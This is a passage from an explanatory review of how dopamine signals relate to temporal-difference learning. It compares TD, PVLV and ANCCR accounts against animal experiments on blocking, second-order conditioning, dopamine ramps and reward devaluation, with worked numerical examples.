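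The researchers traced part of this subtraction to inhibitory cells next to the dopamine neurons. These cells fire throughout the wait for an expected reward. When the researchers used light to excite them, the dopamine response to an unexpected reward shrank, as if the mouse had expected it. When they silenced the cells, the response to an expected reward grew. But Ju Tian and colleagues found in 2016 that many of the cells that send input to dopamine neurons already carry mixed signals about reward and expectation, so the brain may do the subtraction in several places.

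### Stimulation in place of surprise

To test whether dopamine causes learning, researchers can add a light-sensitive protein to dopamine neurons and switch the neurons on or off with a laser. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) showed that activating these neurons about as briefly as a natural reward does was enough to reinforce an action in mice. But food reinforces actions too, so this result doesn't show whether dopamine acts as a reward or as a reward prediction error.

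Blocking can help separate the two, because an animal that already expects a reward normally learns little about a second cue. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether an artificial dopamine burst could restore the missing prediction error. They trained rats for about two weeks to expect sucrose during a sound. For four more days, they paired the sound with a flashing light and gave the same sucrose. In one group, a laser excited dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a part of the midbrain, for one second at each sucrose delivery. A second group received the same laser light but lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for it to excite the neurons, and a third received the stimulation between trials.

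On the last day, the rats saw the flashing light alone, with no laser or sucrose. On the first trial, the rats that had received stimulation when they got sucrose spent more time at the sucrose port than either control group. Averaged over all three trials, the difference between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

TD learning explains this. Suppose the sound has a weight of 1, the flashing light has a weight of 0, and the sucrose is worth 1. Without the laser, the error is 0 and the light's weight doesn't change. If the laser adds 0.4 to the error and the learning rate is 0.5, both weights rise by 0.2. On the next trial, the two cues together predict 1.4, which is 0.4 more than the sucrose is worth. The laser adds 0.4 again, so the error is 0 and the light's weight stays at 0.2.

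Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser had instead made the sucrose more valuable. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sucrose that rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. Stimulation might also have acted as a second reward, separate from the sucrose. The researchers thought this unlikely because the rat would need to keep two separate sets of predictions, whereas blocking shows that cues compete to predict a reward.

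That objection is stronger against their other experiments, which tested whether stimulation could cancel a negative error. The researchers replaced an expected sucrose reward with water, or with nothing, and stimulated dopamine neurons at the usual time. The rats kept going to the port more than the controls did, and some of the difference lasted into the next day, when there was no stimulation. But the rats would also have kept going if the stimulation were simply a new reward. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice press a lever for this kind of stimulation even when it comes with a foot shock.

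Silencing dopamine neurons gives evidence that doesn't depend on an artificial reward. Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment in which rats learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. When the cues appeared together, the rats expected six pellets and got six, so the cues should have kept their value. But the researchers silenced dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three pellets. The rats later responded less to one of the cues, as if some of the food had been missing. The other cue kept its value because the rats still got three pellets after it when it appeared alone.

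### Cues that gain value without a reward

In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) used no natural reward. Their rats saw a light and heard a tone for seven seconds, 25 times per session, and a laser excited dopamine neurons for the last five seconds of each cue. The rats soon began to move when the cue started, usually before the laser came on. Rats that got the cue and the laser at separate times did not begin to move at the cue.

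The cue's later effect depended on which neurons the researchers had stimulated. In some rats they stimulated the VTA, and in others the *substantia nigra*, a neighbouring region whose dopamine neurons mostly connect to the dorsal striatum.

| | VTA | Substantia nigra |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the cue | Approached the light, and later also turned in circles | Moved off faster, turning in circles |
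| Pressed a lever to get the cue alone | Yes | No |
| Poked their noses into a hole to get the laser | Yes | Yes, about as much |

The lever test is the important one for back-chaining because it showed that the cue had become a conditioned reinforcer, like the poker chips in Wolfe's experiment, though food had never followed it. Of the neurons connecting to different parts of the striatum, only those connecting to the core of the nucleus accumbens had this effect. Neurons connecting to its inner shell could reinforce a nose poke but gave the cue no influence on behavior.

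These results fit quite well with a model in which the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor. In that model, stimulating dopamine in the actor would strengthen an action without making the cue valuable. The results fit less well with the idea that dopamine sends a single error signal everywhere, since the effects depended so much on where the dopamine went.

Saunders and colleagues also measured activity in the VTA neurons they were stimulating. Over 12 sessions, these neurons developed a response to the cue. When the laser did not come on, their activity dipped at the time it was expected. The circuit that subtracts expected reward had apparently learned to subtract expected stimulation. Five seconds of stimulation is far longer than a natural burst, but one second per trial was also enough to make the rats move when the cue came on.

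In monkeys, stimulating dopamine neurons can add to the value of a cue that already predicts a drink. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that within 20 to 25 repetitions, monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation over one followed by the same juice alone. Dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the preferred picture, although the original report, *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, bases this finding on eight neurons in one monkey.

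### Passing value to an earlier cue

All these experiments stimulate or silence dopamine neurons around the time of a reward, or in place of one. For value to spread further back, the dopamine response to a cue must also cause the animal to learn about whatever came before that cue. *Second-order conditioning* isolates this step. For example, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food, and then learns, without any food present, that a light predicts the tone.

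The Rescorla–Wagner model, an older theory of learning, has trouble explaining how a light gains value when it is followed by a tone that already predicts food. Its error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so a light followed by the tone and no food should gain nothing or even lose value. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* explains that TD learning succeeds because its error also includes the value of the next state. Suppose the tone is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the tone first follows the light, the error is 0.9 and the light's value rises to 0.45. The missing food then reduces the tone's value to 0.5. After a few more trials the light's value starts to fall too, so experimenters have to keep the light–tone training short.

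Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that rats valued a second-order cue enough to work for it. Such a cue is followed by a second cue that the rats have already learned to associate with reward. The rats would not work for the first cue if the two cues had been paired before the second was paired with reward.

Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference*, tested whether this transfer of value depends on dopamine. They gave 16 rats a light-sensitive protein that let a laser silence their VTA dopamine neurons, and trained them to expect food after a visual cue, A. Then, over two sessions, they played one of two new sounds, C or D, before A and gave no food. On C trials, the laser silenced the neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting just before A. On D trials,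 it silenced them for just as long, but two or three minutes after A ended.

When the researchers later played each sound alone, the rats went to the food port less during C than during D. In a TD learner, setting the error to zero when A starts would leave C with no value and let D gain value as usual.

Maes and colleagues had first run a blocking experiment on the same rats, which tests another explanation: that the dopamine response to A is itself the prediction of food. If it were, silencing it would also stop C from gaining value, because A would no longer seem worth anything. In the blocking experiment, A appeared together with a new sound, X, followed by food, and the laser silenced the neurons as A started. If this had erased the prediction, the food would have been a surprise and the rats should have learned about X. They learned no more about X than about another blocked sound,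 Y, for which the laser came between trials. They did learn about a control sound, Z, that was not blocked.

Together the two experiments are the closest test so far of value passing from one cue to an earlier one. The statistical evidence for the main result is modest, because the reported p of 0.03 for the difference between C and D corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A separate group of rats that had not done the blocking experiment showed the same result, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Rats without the light-sensitive protein learned about both sounds.

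Starkweather and Uchida point out a weakness in the blocking half. The laser covered only the start of A, so a prediction carried by dopamine could have recovered before the food arrived and still blocked X. Nobody recorded the dopamine neurons during the experiment, so it is unclear exactly what the laser did to their signal.

Silencing the dopamine response to a cue does not always affect learning. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice chose between left and right after seeing a picture. Changing dopamine activity at the outcome altered their later choices, but changing it at the picture did not. TD learning can explain this, because a prediction error at the picture should update the value of whatever came before it, and nothing the mice did before the picture affected their reward.

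The more serious challenge concerns what animals learn from dopamine signals. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats learned about cues while the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues gained no value of their own. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their own result doesn't show whether cue C failed to gain value or the rats failed to learn that cue C led to cue A.

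### Learning cues without a chain

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a different way to produce the same dopamine responses in 2007. Their model is called *PVLV*, for "primary value, learned value", and uses two systems in place of a chain of predictions. The primary value system learns how much reward to expect at the moment when it is due. The learned value system learns which cues come before reward. In simplified form:

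- When reward arrives or is due, the dopamine signal is the reward minus the primary system's prediction. Both systems then adjust their predictions towards the reward.
- At other times, the dopamine signal comes from the learned value of any cue that appears. The learned value system does not update, so a cue doesn't lose value just because the reward hasn't come yet.

Suppose a light stays on for three seconds until juice worth 1 arrives, and the learning rate is 0.5. After one trial, both systems predict 0.5. On the second trial, the dopamine signal is 0.5 at the light, 0 during the wait and 0.5 at the juice. A TD(0) learner that divides the wait into one-second steps would not respond to the light until the fourth trial. PVLV also works better when the length of the wait varies, because value does not have to pass back through each second of the wait to reach the light. But if the light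 goes off before the reward comes, the brain has to keep the light in mind until then.

PVLV needs another mechanism to explain second-order conditioning, because its learned value system updates only when reward is present or due. O'Reilly and colleagues assigned first-order and second-order learning to different parts of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional learning. They cited experiments in which rats with damage to one part, the basolateral amygdala, could still learn that a cue predicted food but failed at second-order conditioning. They argued that this fits PVLV and not TD learning, which uses the same rule for both. But the result doesn't rule out TD learning, because a brain could apply one rule in several places, and damage to one of them could affect only one kind of learning.

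The result from Maes and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the models either, because in PVLV a valued cue also triggers dopamine, which could train a separate second-order system. Recordings made during the wait between cue and reward are more informative. Amo and colleagues found that the dopamine signal in mice shifts slowly from the reward back to the cue. This favours TD learning, because PVLV has no error that moves gradually in this way.

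A silencing experiment could test the difference between TD learning and PVLV. Rats would learn a whole sequence from the start (light, then tone, then sucrose) while a laser silenced their dopamine neurons each time the tone began. In TD(0), the light could gain no value, because the only error that could train it occurs at the tone. In PVLV, the light could still gain value directly from the sucrose. A TD learner with a long eligibility trace would also give the light some value this way, so the experimenters would need to make the gap between light and sucrose longer than the trace, and keep the light on throughout so that PVLV could still link it to the sucrose. But the light would then still be active when the sucrose arrived, so a TD learner could also connect the two directly.

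## Findings that strain the temporal-difference account of dopamine

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) trained mice on a first cue that led to a second cue and then to sugar water. A laser silenced the mice's dopamine neurons from the start of the second cue until the reward. Their TD simulations predicted that the mice would not learn to expect the reward and that the first cue would come to lower dopamine. Instead, every mouse learned, and the first cue came to raise dopamine.

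This was the last of eleven tests that, in the researchers' view, TD learning failed. They proposed instead a model that works backward from rewards to their likely causes.

### Looking back from the reward

A TD learner stores what is likely to follow each cue. The model of Jeong and colleagues, called ANCCR (short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", pronounced "anchor"), stores what usually came before each reward. In simplified form, it works like this:

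1. Each cue leaves a fading trace. Whenever a reward arrives, the model updates its average of how strong the cue's trace is at such moments.
2. It subtracts the trace's average strength at all times. The result is positive only if the cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain.
3. It turns this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule: P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).
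4. It combines the backward and forward associations and subtracts whatever other cues already explain.

Dopamine then signals how much the current event counts as a "meaningful causal target", an event whose causes are worth learning. Food is such a target from the start, and a cue becomes one by causing food.

Suppose a light comes on 100 times, and juice follows ten of those times and never comes without the light. The backward association, P(light | juice), is 1, and the forward prediction, P(juice | light), is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. If the juice then stops, the forward prediction falls towards 0 because the rate of juice does. The backward association stays at 1 because the model updates it only when juice arrives. An animal could therefore stop responding to the light and still remember that juice used to follow it. If ten extra drops of juice came without the light instead, the backward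 association would fall to 0.5 and the forward prediction would stay at 0.5 × 20/100 = 0.1.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for TD errors is strongest. These were some of the results:

| Test | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Shrinks slightly with experience | Grows | Grew in every mouse |
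| Sugar water comes after a long gap instead of a short one | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| The delay from cue to reward goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Cue response falls | Little change | No significant change |
| The reward stops coming | Cue response falls to zero as licking stops | Stays positive | Stayed positive long after licking stopped |
| A new cue starts while the mouse awaits the last cue's reward | Dip | Small rise | Small rise |
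| One cue leads to another, then to reward | Second cue's response grows first | Both grow together | Both grew together, then separated |

They also saw no sign of the backward-moving dopamine peak that Amo and colleagues had reported.

Several of the TD predictions depend on details that the theory leaves open. A learner that treats the whole gap between rewards as one state lowers that state's value slightly at every moment without reward, so a reward after a long gap should be more surprising, as it was for the mice. The new cue during a wait produces a dip only if the learner restarts its count. Suppose each reward is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 per second, the first reward is one second away and the new cue's reward is three seconds away. The learner's value estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.73 if it forgets the first reward, but rises to 1.63 if it keeps track of both.

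Eligibility traces can explain why the responses to two successive cues grew together, since a long trace gives both cues value after the first reward. In the silencing experiment, the prediction that the mice would fail to learn depends on how a TD model represents several seconds of silencing. The laser cut dopamine by about 0.6 times the response to the reward. If the model subtracts 0.6 from the error once, as the second cue starts, then the first cue should still have a final value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, assuming no discounting. If the model subtracts 0.6 at three successive moments, the first cue's final value is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

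The growing dopamine response to sugar water given at random is harder for TD learning to explain, because the first reward should be at least as surprising as any later one. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that they didn't have to discover that sugar water was good. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that some unusual choice of states might still let TD learning explain the result. They regarded this freedom to choose states as a fault in the theory, because it makes TD learning very hard to disprove.

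### Extra water, with and without a warning

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that smell A brought water 75% of the time and smell B brought none. On another 40% of trials, nothing happened. The researchers then gave one group free water on 75% of these empty trials. A second group got the same extra water, but always after a third smell, C.

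In both groups, the chance of water with smell A minus the chance without the smell fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But only the mice that got unannounced water licked less after smell A, and their dopamine response to it also fell much more than the other group's.

In TD learning, the error at smell A is the value at the smell minus the value just before it. Smell A still predicts as much water as before, but unannounced water raises the value of the wait between trials. If the value at smell A is 0.6 and the value of the wait rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Water that follows smell C is always a few seconds away, so discounting makes it add less to the value of the wait than unannounced water does.

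This explanation works only if the TD learner has suitable states for the wait. A learner with no such states predicts no change in either group, and one with a perfect clock predicts a similar fall in both. The best-fitting version had just two states, one for early in the wait and one for when a trial is about to start. The longer the mouse waits, the more strongly it believes that it is in the second state. The licking of the mice that got free water supports this. After smell B, which meant no water for at least ten seconds, they stopped licking and then gradually started again.

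Qian and colleagues chose these states by hand, so they could have picked ones that fit the results. They therefore also trained small neural networks that received only the smells and the water, and learned from TD errors. The networks developed similar states without being given them and reproduced the dopamine results. ANCCR failed to reproduce these results in any of 21,000 combinations of settings, because the smells and rewards were about equally frequent in both groups and its backward associations therefore hardly differed.

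The TD account does not fully explain why the mice licked less even though smell A was still worth as much as before. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues from the same experiment that the dopamine burst at a cue helps drive the response directly, as well as training it.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, replied that the mice may have treated smells A and C as much the same. Every drop of water would then still have followed a familiar kind of smell, which would have protected the association with smell A. They point out that the mice learned about smell C unusually fast.

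Researchers also tested whether rewards can erase a memory, as ANCCR predicts. Mice learned that tones A and B each brought sugar water half the time. Then tone A stopped bringing any. One group heard only tone A, while a second group also heard tone B, which still brought sugar water. After a further stage in which neither tone brought any, the researchers restored the original rewards. The first group started licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second group relearned as slowly as it had first learned, and 40% of its mice never relearned. According to ANCCR, each reward that came without tone A weakened the memory that tone A comes before rewards. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons during those rewards, the mice relearned quickly.

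A TD learner can keep an old value if it treats the unrewarded sessions as a new situation and stores a separate value for them. In a test of this possibility, a third group of mice heard only tone A, without reward, for five days, which should have left the old value stored. On later days they heard only tone B, with rewards. These mice also relearned tone A slowly.

Another possible explanation is that the tones were similar, and mice rewarded after tone B but not after tone A may have learned to tell them apart, so that new rewards after B no longer helped them relearn A. But free sugar water given without any tone could not have taught this distinction, and it slowed the relearning of both tones. The network that Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. Each theory now needs an added assumption to fit the data supporting the other, and neither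 has a settled rule for when to apply it.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

The laboratory that developed ANCCR has also found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Burke, Taylor and colleagues paired a short tone with sugar water and varied only the time between trials (*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, 2026).

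| Time between trials | Trials before mice licked to the tone | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, a mouse that got a tenth as many rewards learned about ten times as much from each. Dopamine responses followed the same pattern. The tone began to raise dopamine after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps.

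How fast the mice learned depended mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind. Having only a few trials a day does not explain why longer gaps sped up learning, because mice that got six trials a day with one-minute gaps learned slowly, even when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. The total number of sounds does not explain it either, because mice with ten-minute gaps still learned quickly when the researchers filled the gaps with other tones. Two helpings of chocolate milk, a different reward, in each gap slowed learning only a little, to 12 trials.

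ANCCR predicts the rule because it updates the backward association only at rewards. Both terms in its version of Bayes' rule must cover the same past period, or the model would combine old evidence about cues with recent evidence about rates. If rewards become ten times rarer, each reward must therefore count ten times as much.

A TD model can use any learning rate, including one that increases with the time between rewards. When Burke and colleagues used such a rate, the TD model fitted the licking nearly as well as ANCCR did. But they took the scaling rule from ANCCR, and nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should scale this way. The adjusted TD model also failed to reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. With one hour between rewards, the rule predicts learning after about 1.3 trials, so something else limits learning when rewards are that rare.

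TD(0) carries value back one step per run, so ten times as many runs in an hour should carry it ten times as far. Burke and colleagues' mice, however, gained nothing from extra trials in the same amount of time. If this also holds for chains of steps, it is a serious problem for TD(0), but the experiments used a single cue and so do not show what happens in a chain.

### Dopamine that climbs towards the goal

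In 2013, Mark Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine in the striatum rose steadily as rats ran through a maze towards a familiar reward. A trained TD learner should not show this *ramp*, because expected progress along a familiar route produces no prediction error.

HyungGoo Kim and colleagues tested in 2020 whether dopamine in these tasks signals prediction error or value itself, which also climbs towards a goal. They moved mice through a virtual corridor and sometimes teleported them closer to the reward. Dopamine jumped briefly after a teleport, as a prediction error would, whereas a value signal should have jumped to a higher level and stayed there. The jump was larger when the teleport covered more distance or ended nearer the reward.

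If ramps are errors, something must keep producing them after the animal has learned the route. A *dual-process* model proposed in 2026 finds the source in a second set of values. The animal has slowly learned cached values and also infers values from a model of the world, by discounting the expected reward by the distance to it. The error uses both kinds of value for the next state but only the cached value for the present one:

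V_net(s′) = kV_inferred(s′) + (1 − k)V_cached(s′)

δ = r + γV_net(s′) − V_cached(s)

Suppose k is 0.5 and the agent in the key example already knows where the food is, but its cached values are still near zero. The step into the corridor gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.36. Reaching the key gives about 0.41 and reaching the door 0.45, so the errors form a ramp. These errors halve when the cached values reach half their limits, and vanish when the cached values are correct. The agent can run straight to the food throughout, because the inferred values can guide it before the cached ones are accurate.

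The model leaves inferred values out of the last term because the error is meant to correct cached values. If the last term also included the inferred value of the present state, the inferred parts would cancel, since 0.9 × 0.81 is 0.729. Only half the ordinary TD error would remain, so learning would be slower than without the inferred values. Simulations of the model confirmed this.

The model fits several findings. Akash Guru and colleagues recorded dopamine in mice that ran back and forth between a large and a small drink. Ramps appeared within the first few runs, faded over many days, and came back when the researchers swapped the drinks. In the rat maze described earlier, where rewards kept changing, a reward at one goal raised the ramp on the next visit even if the rat took another route. The model predicts this because a change in the food's expected value alters all the inferred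 values at once. It also predicts the bump that John Mikhael and colleagues saw when a virtual corridor gradually darkened. Dopamine rose faster than usual at first, then fell below its normal ramp as the mice became less sure where they were.

These are simulations of experiments that other researchers had already run, and one needed a special assumption. When Kim and colleagues paused the mice after a teleport, the model's inferred values would have kept producing an error throughout the pause, so the simulation switched them off whenever the animal stood still. The model is also given the distances, with no account of how the brain works them out. Silencing the connections from frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would be a direct test, because it should abolish the ramps if those connections carry the inferred values.

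Other explanations keep a single set of values but make learning imperfect. For example, if the brain slowly forgets values, each run has to restore them, so prediction errors never disappear. Forgetting doesn't easily explain why some ramps fade after long training. Ramps also depend on the time between trials. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves. The dual-process model's equations don't obviously predict this.

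### Surprises that involve no reward

The dual-process model and the belief states of Qian and colleagues both assume that dopamine neurons receive the results of inference. Good evidence for this comes from a 2017 experiment in which Clara Starkweather and colleagues gave mice a smell and then water after a variable delay. When water always came, dopamine neurons responded less to later deliveries, because the longer a mouse had waited, the sooner it could expect the water. When one trial in ten brought no water, the neurons responded more to later deliveries, because a long wait now suggested that none was coming. The delays were the same in both cases, so the difference in the neurons' responses depended on what the mice could conclude from the wait.

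TD learning can still explain this if its states include the animal's beliefs, but dopamine responses to events that have no value are harder to explain. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports an experiment in which rats learned, without reward, that neutral cue A came before neutral cue B, and C before D. Dopamine responses to B and D shrank as those cues became predictable. When the researchers swapped B and D, so that D followed A and B followed C, the responses returned. None of the cues predicted reward, so a reward prediction error should have been zero both before and after the swap.

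In reply, Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2018 that the learner uses the TD rule to predict future sights, sounds and smells as well as rewards, with a separate TD error for each prediction. The learner can then learn that cue A predicts cue B by the same rule it uses to learn that a tone predicts food. This would explain why the rats in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* learned which events followed their cues without coming to value the cues. But a single dopamine level can't carry a separate error for each feature, so different neurons would have to carry different errors, or other signals would have to identify what was surprising.

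### Many dopamine signals

Dopamine neurons differ from one another even in their responses to reward. In *distributional* reinforcement learning, the brain learns a range of possible returns and not only their average. Suppose a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. An ordinary learner settles on a value of 5. One that learns three times as much from positive errors as from negative ones settles on 7.5, where the upward corrections (3 × 2.5) balance the downward ones (1 × 7.5). One with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If six drops arrive, the learner with a value of 7.5 has a negative error and the other two have positive errors.

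Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice switched from a dip to a burst at different reward sizes, and that those switching at larger rewards gave more weight to positive errors. In *Nature* in 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues reported that neurons in the striatum carried signals about the spread of rewards, with D1 cells mainly reflecting the upper end of the range and D2 cells the lower end. Removing dopamine input disrupted these signals but left those about average value intact.

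Dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount future reward. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another, and that the differences appeared in both ramps and responses to cues. With a single discount rate, a large, delayed reward can have the same value as a small, immediate one. At a discount factor of 0.5 per second, four drops delivered two seconds from now are worth the same as one drop now, but at 0.9 they are worth 3.24 drops. An animal with both rates can therefore tell the two apart. In another 2025 *Nature* paper, Margarida Sousa and colleagues used the neurons' first response to a cue to decode a rough map of how much reward would come and when.

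These findings extend TD learning without overturning it, since each neuron could still follow a TD rule with its own settings. But those settings matter for long chains. Twenty steps before a reward of 1, the value is 0.12 for a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 and about a millionth for one with a discount factor of 0.5. Learning the early steps would have to rely on neurons with high discount factors.

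Unpleasant events are harder for the account to explain. A TD error should fall when something bad happens unexpectedly, and in some regions dopamine does fall. Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues (2022), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value or prediction error*, played rats loud white noise, which rats avoid although it is not painful. The first burst lowered dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. From the fifth pairing, a tone played before the noise lowered it too. These responses resemble a TD error with its sign reversed. But the noise still lowered dopamine after the tone had come to predict it, and days of further training shifted the response only partly to the tone. Noise at 96 decibels also lowered dopamine no more than noise at 70, although the rats clearly disliked it more.

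Dopamine may already have been near its lowest level at 70 decibels, which would hide any effect of loudness. This does not explain why predicted noise still lowered dopamine. Prediction did make some difference, since dopamine recovered more slowly after unexpected noise.

Unpleasant events raise dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where Menegas and colleagues also saw strong responses to new smells. The group later found that the dopamine neurons projecting to this region reinforce avoidance of threatening things, so their signal may train an animal to keep its distance. For novelty responses elsewhere, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan had suggested an explanation in 2002 that fits the TD account. If the brain gives new things a small value in advance, as a reason to explore them, their appearance produces a positive TD error. The value and the response then fade if nothing good follows.

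Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to movement. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, in mice choosing left or right according to a sound, this signal behaved like an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal took and how strongly it expected to take it. Suppose a sound has no link with turning left and the learning rate is 0.5. The first left turn after the sound gives an error of 1 and strengthens the link to 0.5. The second gives an error of 0.5 and strengthens it to 0.75. The calculation doesn't include reward, so bad habits would grow as easily as good ones. Modelling and experiments confirmed that the signal could not teach mice the task by itself, but it could make a correct response more stable once reward prediction errors had taught them to choose it.

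### How an early step comes to be valued

In TD learning, the key in the earlier example gains its value from the open door, or directly from the food if a trace lasts long enough. The rat maze results support the first route, because value moved back along the rat's path. The multi-neuron versions use the same route but change which part of the value moves back and how far.

In the dual-process model, the first step toward a reward can gain value at the same time as the later ones. Once the animal knows where the food is and roughly how far away, it infers a value for every place on the way, and dopamine on the next approach starts turning all of these into cached values together. This requires a map of the task, so the model suits a maze better than an unfamiliar sequence of lights and levers, where the animal may not know what leads to what.

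In ANCCR, the food prompts the animal to learn what came before it. The key and the door both regularly precede food, so the animal can associate both with it at the same time. Once the door is a meaningful target, the animal also learns that the key leads to the door. An experiment could distinguish this from TD learning by sometimes giving the animal free food when it has no key. ANCCR predicts that the link from food back to the key would weaken. In TD learning, the key would keep its value, but picking it up would be a smaller improvement.

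Action prediction errors give the early step no value. They could not lead the animal to pick up the key in the first place, but once it had done so often enough, they could keep it picking up the key even after the key lost its value.

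## What happens to a subgoal's value when the goal changes

A key that leads to food loses its use when the food is gone, but a temporal-difference learner has to discover this one step at a time. Suppose the agent in the key example has finished learning, and someone then takes the food away. With TD(0) and the same learning rate of 0.5, the values fall like this:

| After run | Start | Corridor | Key | Door |
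|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The first run changes only the door's value, and the start room keeps its full value until the fourth. In each run, every value falls by exactly as much as it rose in the corresponding run of the original learning. After three runs, the start room's value is almost six times that of the door it leads to.

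The agent therefore keeps fetching the key even though the room is now empty. An actor-critic agent gets an error of −1 at the door on the first run, but it gets no error for picking up the key until the third run, when the error is 0.9 × 0.675 − 0.81 = −0.2025. An agent that compares action values may keep fetching the key for longer, because it chooses the key as long as the key has some value and the alternatives have none.

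Suppose instead that the food is still there, but the agent has eaten the same food somewhere else and become ill. Because the agent wasn't in any of the four states when it became ill, no TD error occurs in them and their values don't change. Psychologists use this situation, called *devaluation*, to test whether an animal's actions depend on what the outcome is worth to it now.

### Rats that no longer want the food

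Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group ill after it ate the food from the lever, and a control group ill after it ate the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever with no food available. The rats with an aversion to the food from the lever pressed less than the control group.

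A TD learner would have pressed equally often in both groups, because the illness never followed a lever press. Pressing without reward lowers cached values in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. Neither does a general loss of motivation to work, because the control rats had also been ill, and later tests showed that their aversion was about as strong as the other group's. The rats must have known which food the lever brought.

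In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. An action that no longer depends on the value of its outcome is a *habit*, and cached values are a natural explanation for it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates this change with an agent that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. The food is worth 1 in training and −1 after devaluation. The agent plans only when the likely improvement in its choice is worth the time planning takes, which happens less often as its cached values become more reliable. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe a similar proposal that the brain relies on either planning or cached values, whichever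 is less uncertain. Planning should dominate early because it makes better use of a few experiences.

However, long training often fails to produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, cites many such failures, including a classic study in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats still pressed much less for alcohol if they had just been drinking it, even after at least 100 sessions of working for it. Some rats had become less sensitive to devaluation since an earlier test and others more sensitive, with no reliable change on average.

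Results in people are no clearer. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training did not strengthen habits, although people at every level of training still responded somewhat for outcomes they no longer had a use for. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), people pressed a key that made a reward more likely, until the researchers changed the rule so that pressing made it less likely. Three days of practice did not make people slower to press less.

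Apparent habits may also result from a devaluation procedure that leaves the outcome fairly attractive. Someone who still wants the snack a little has a reason to keep pressing, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can mistake such goal-directed actions for habits.

### Tasting the food in a new state

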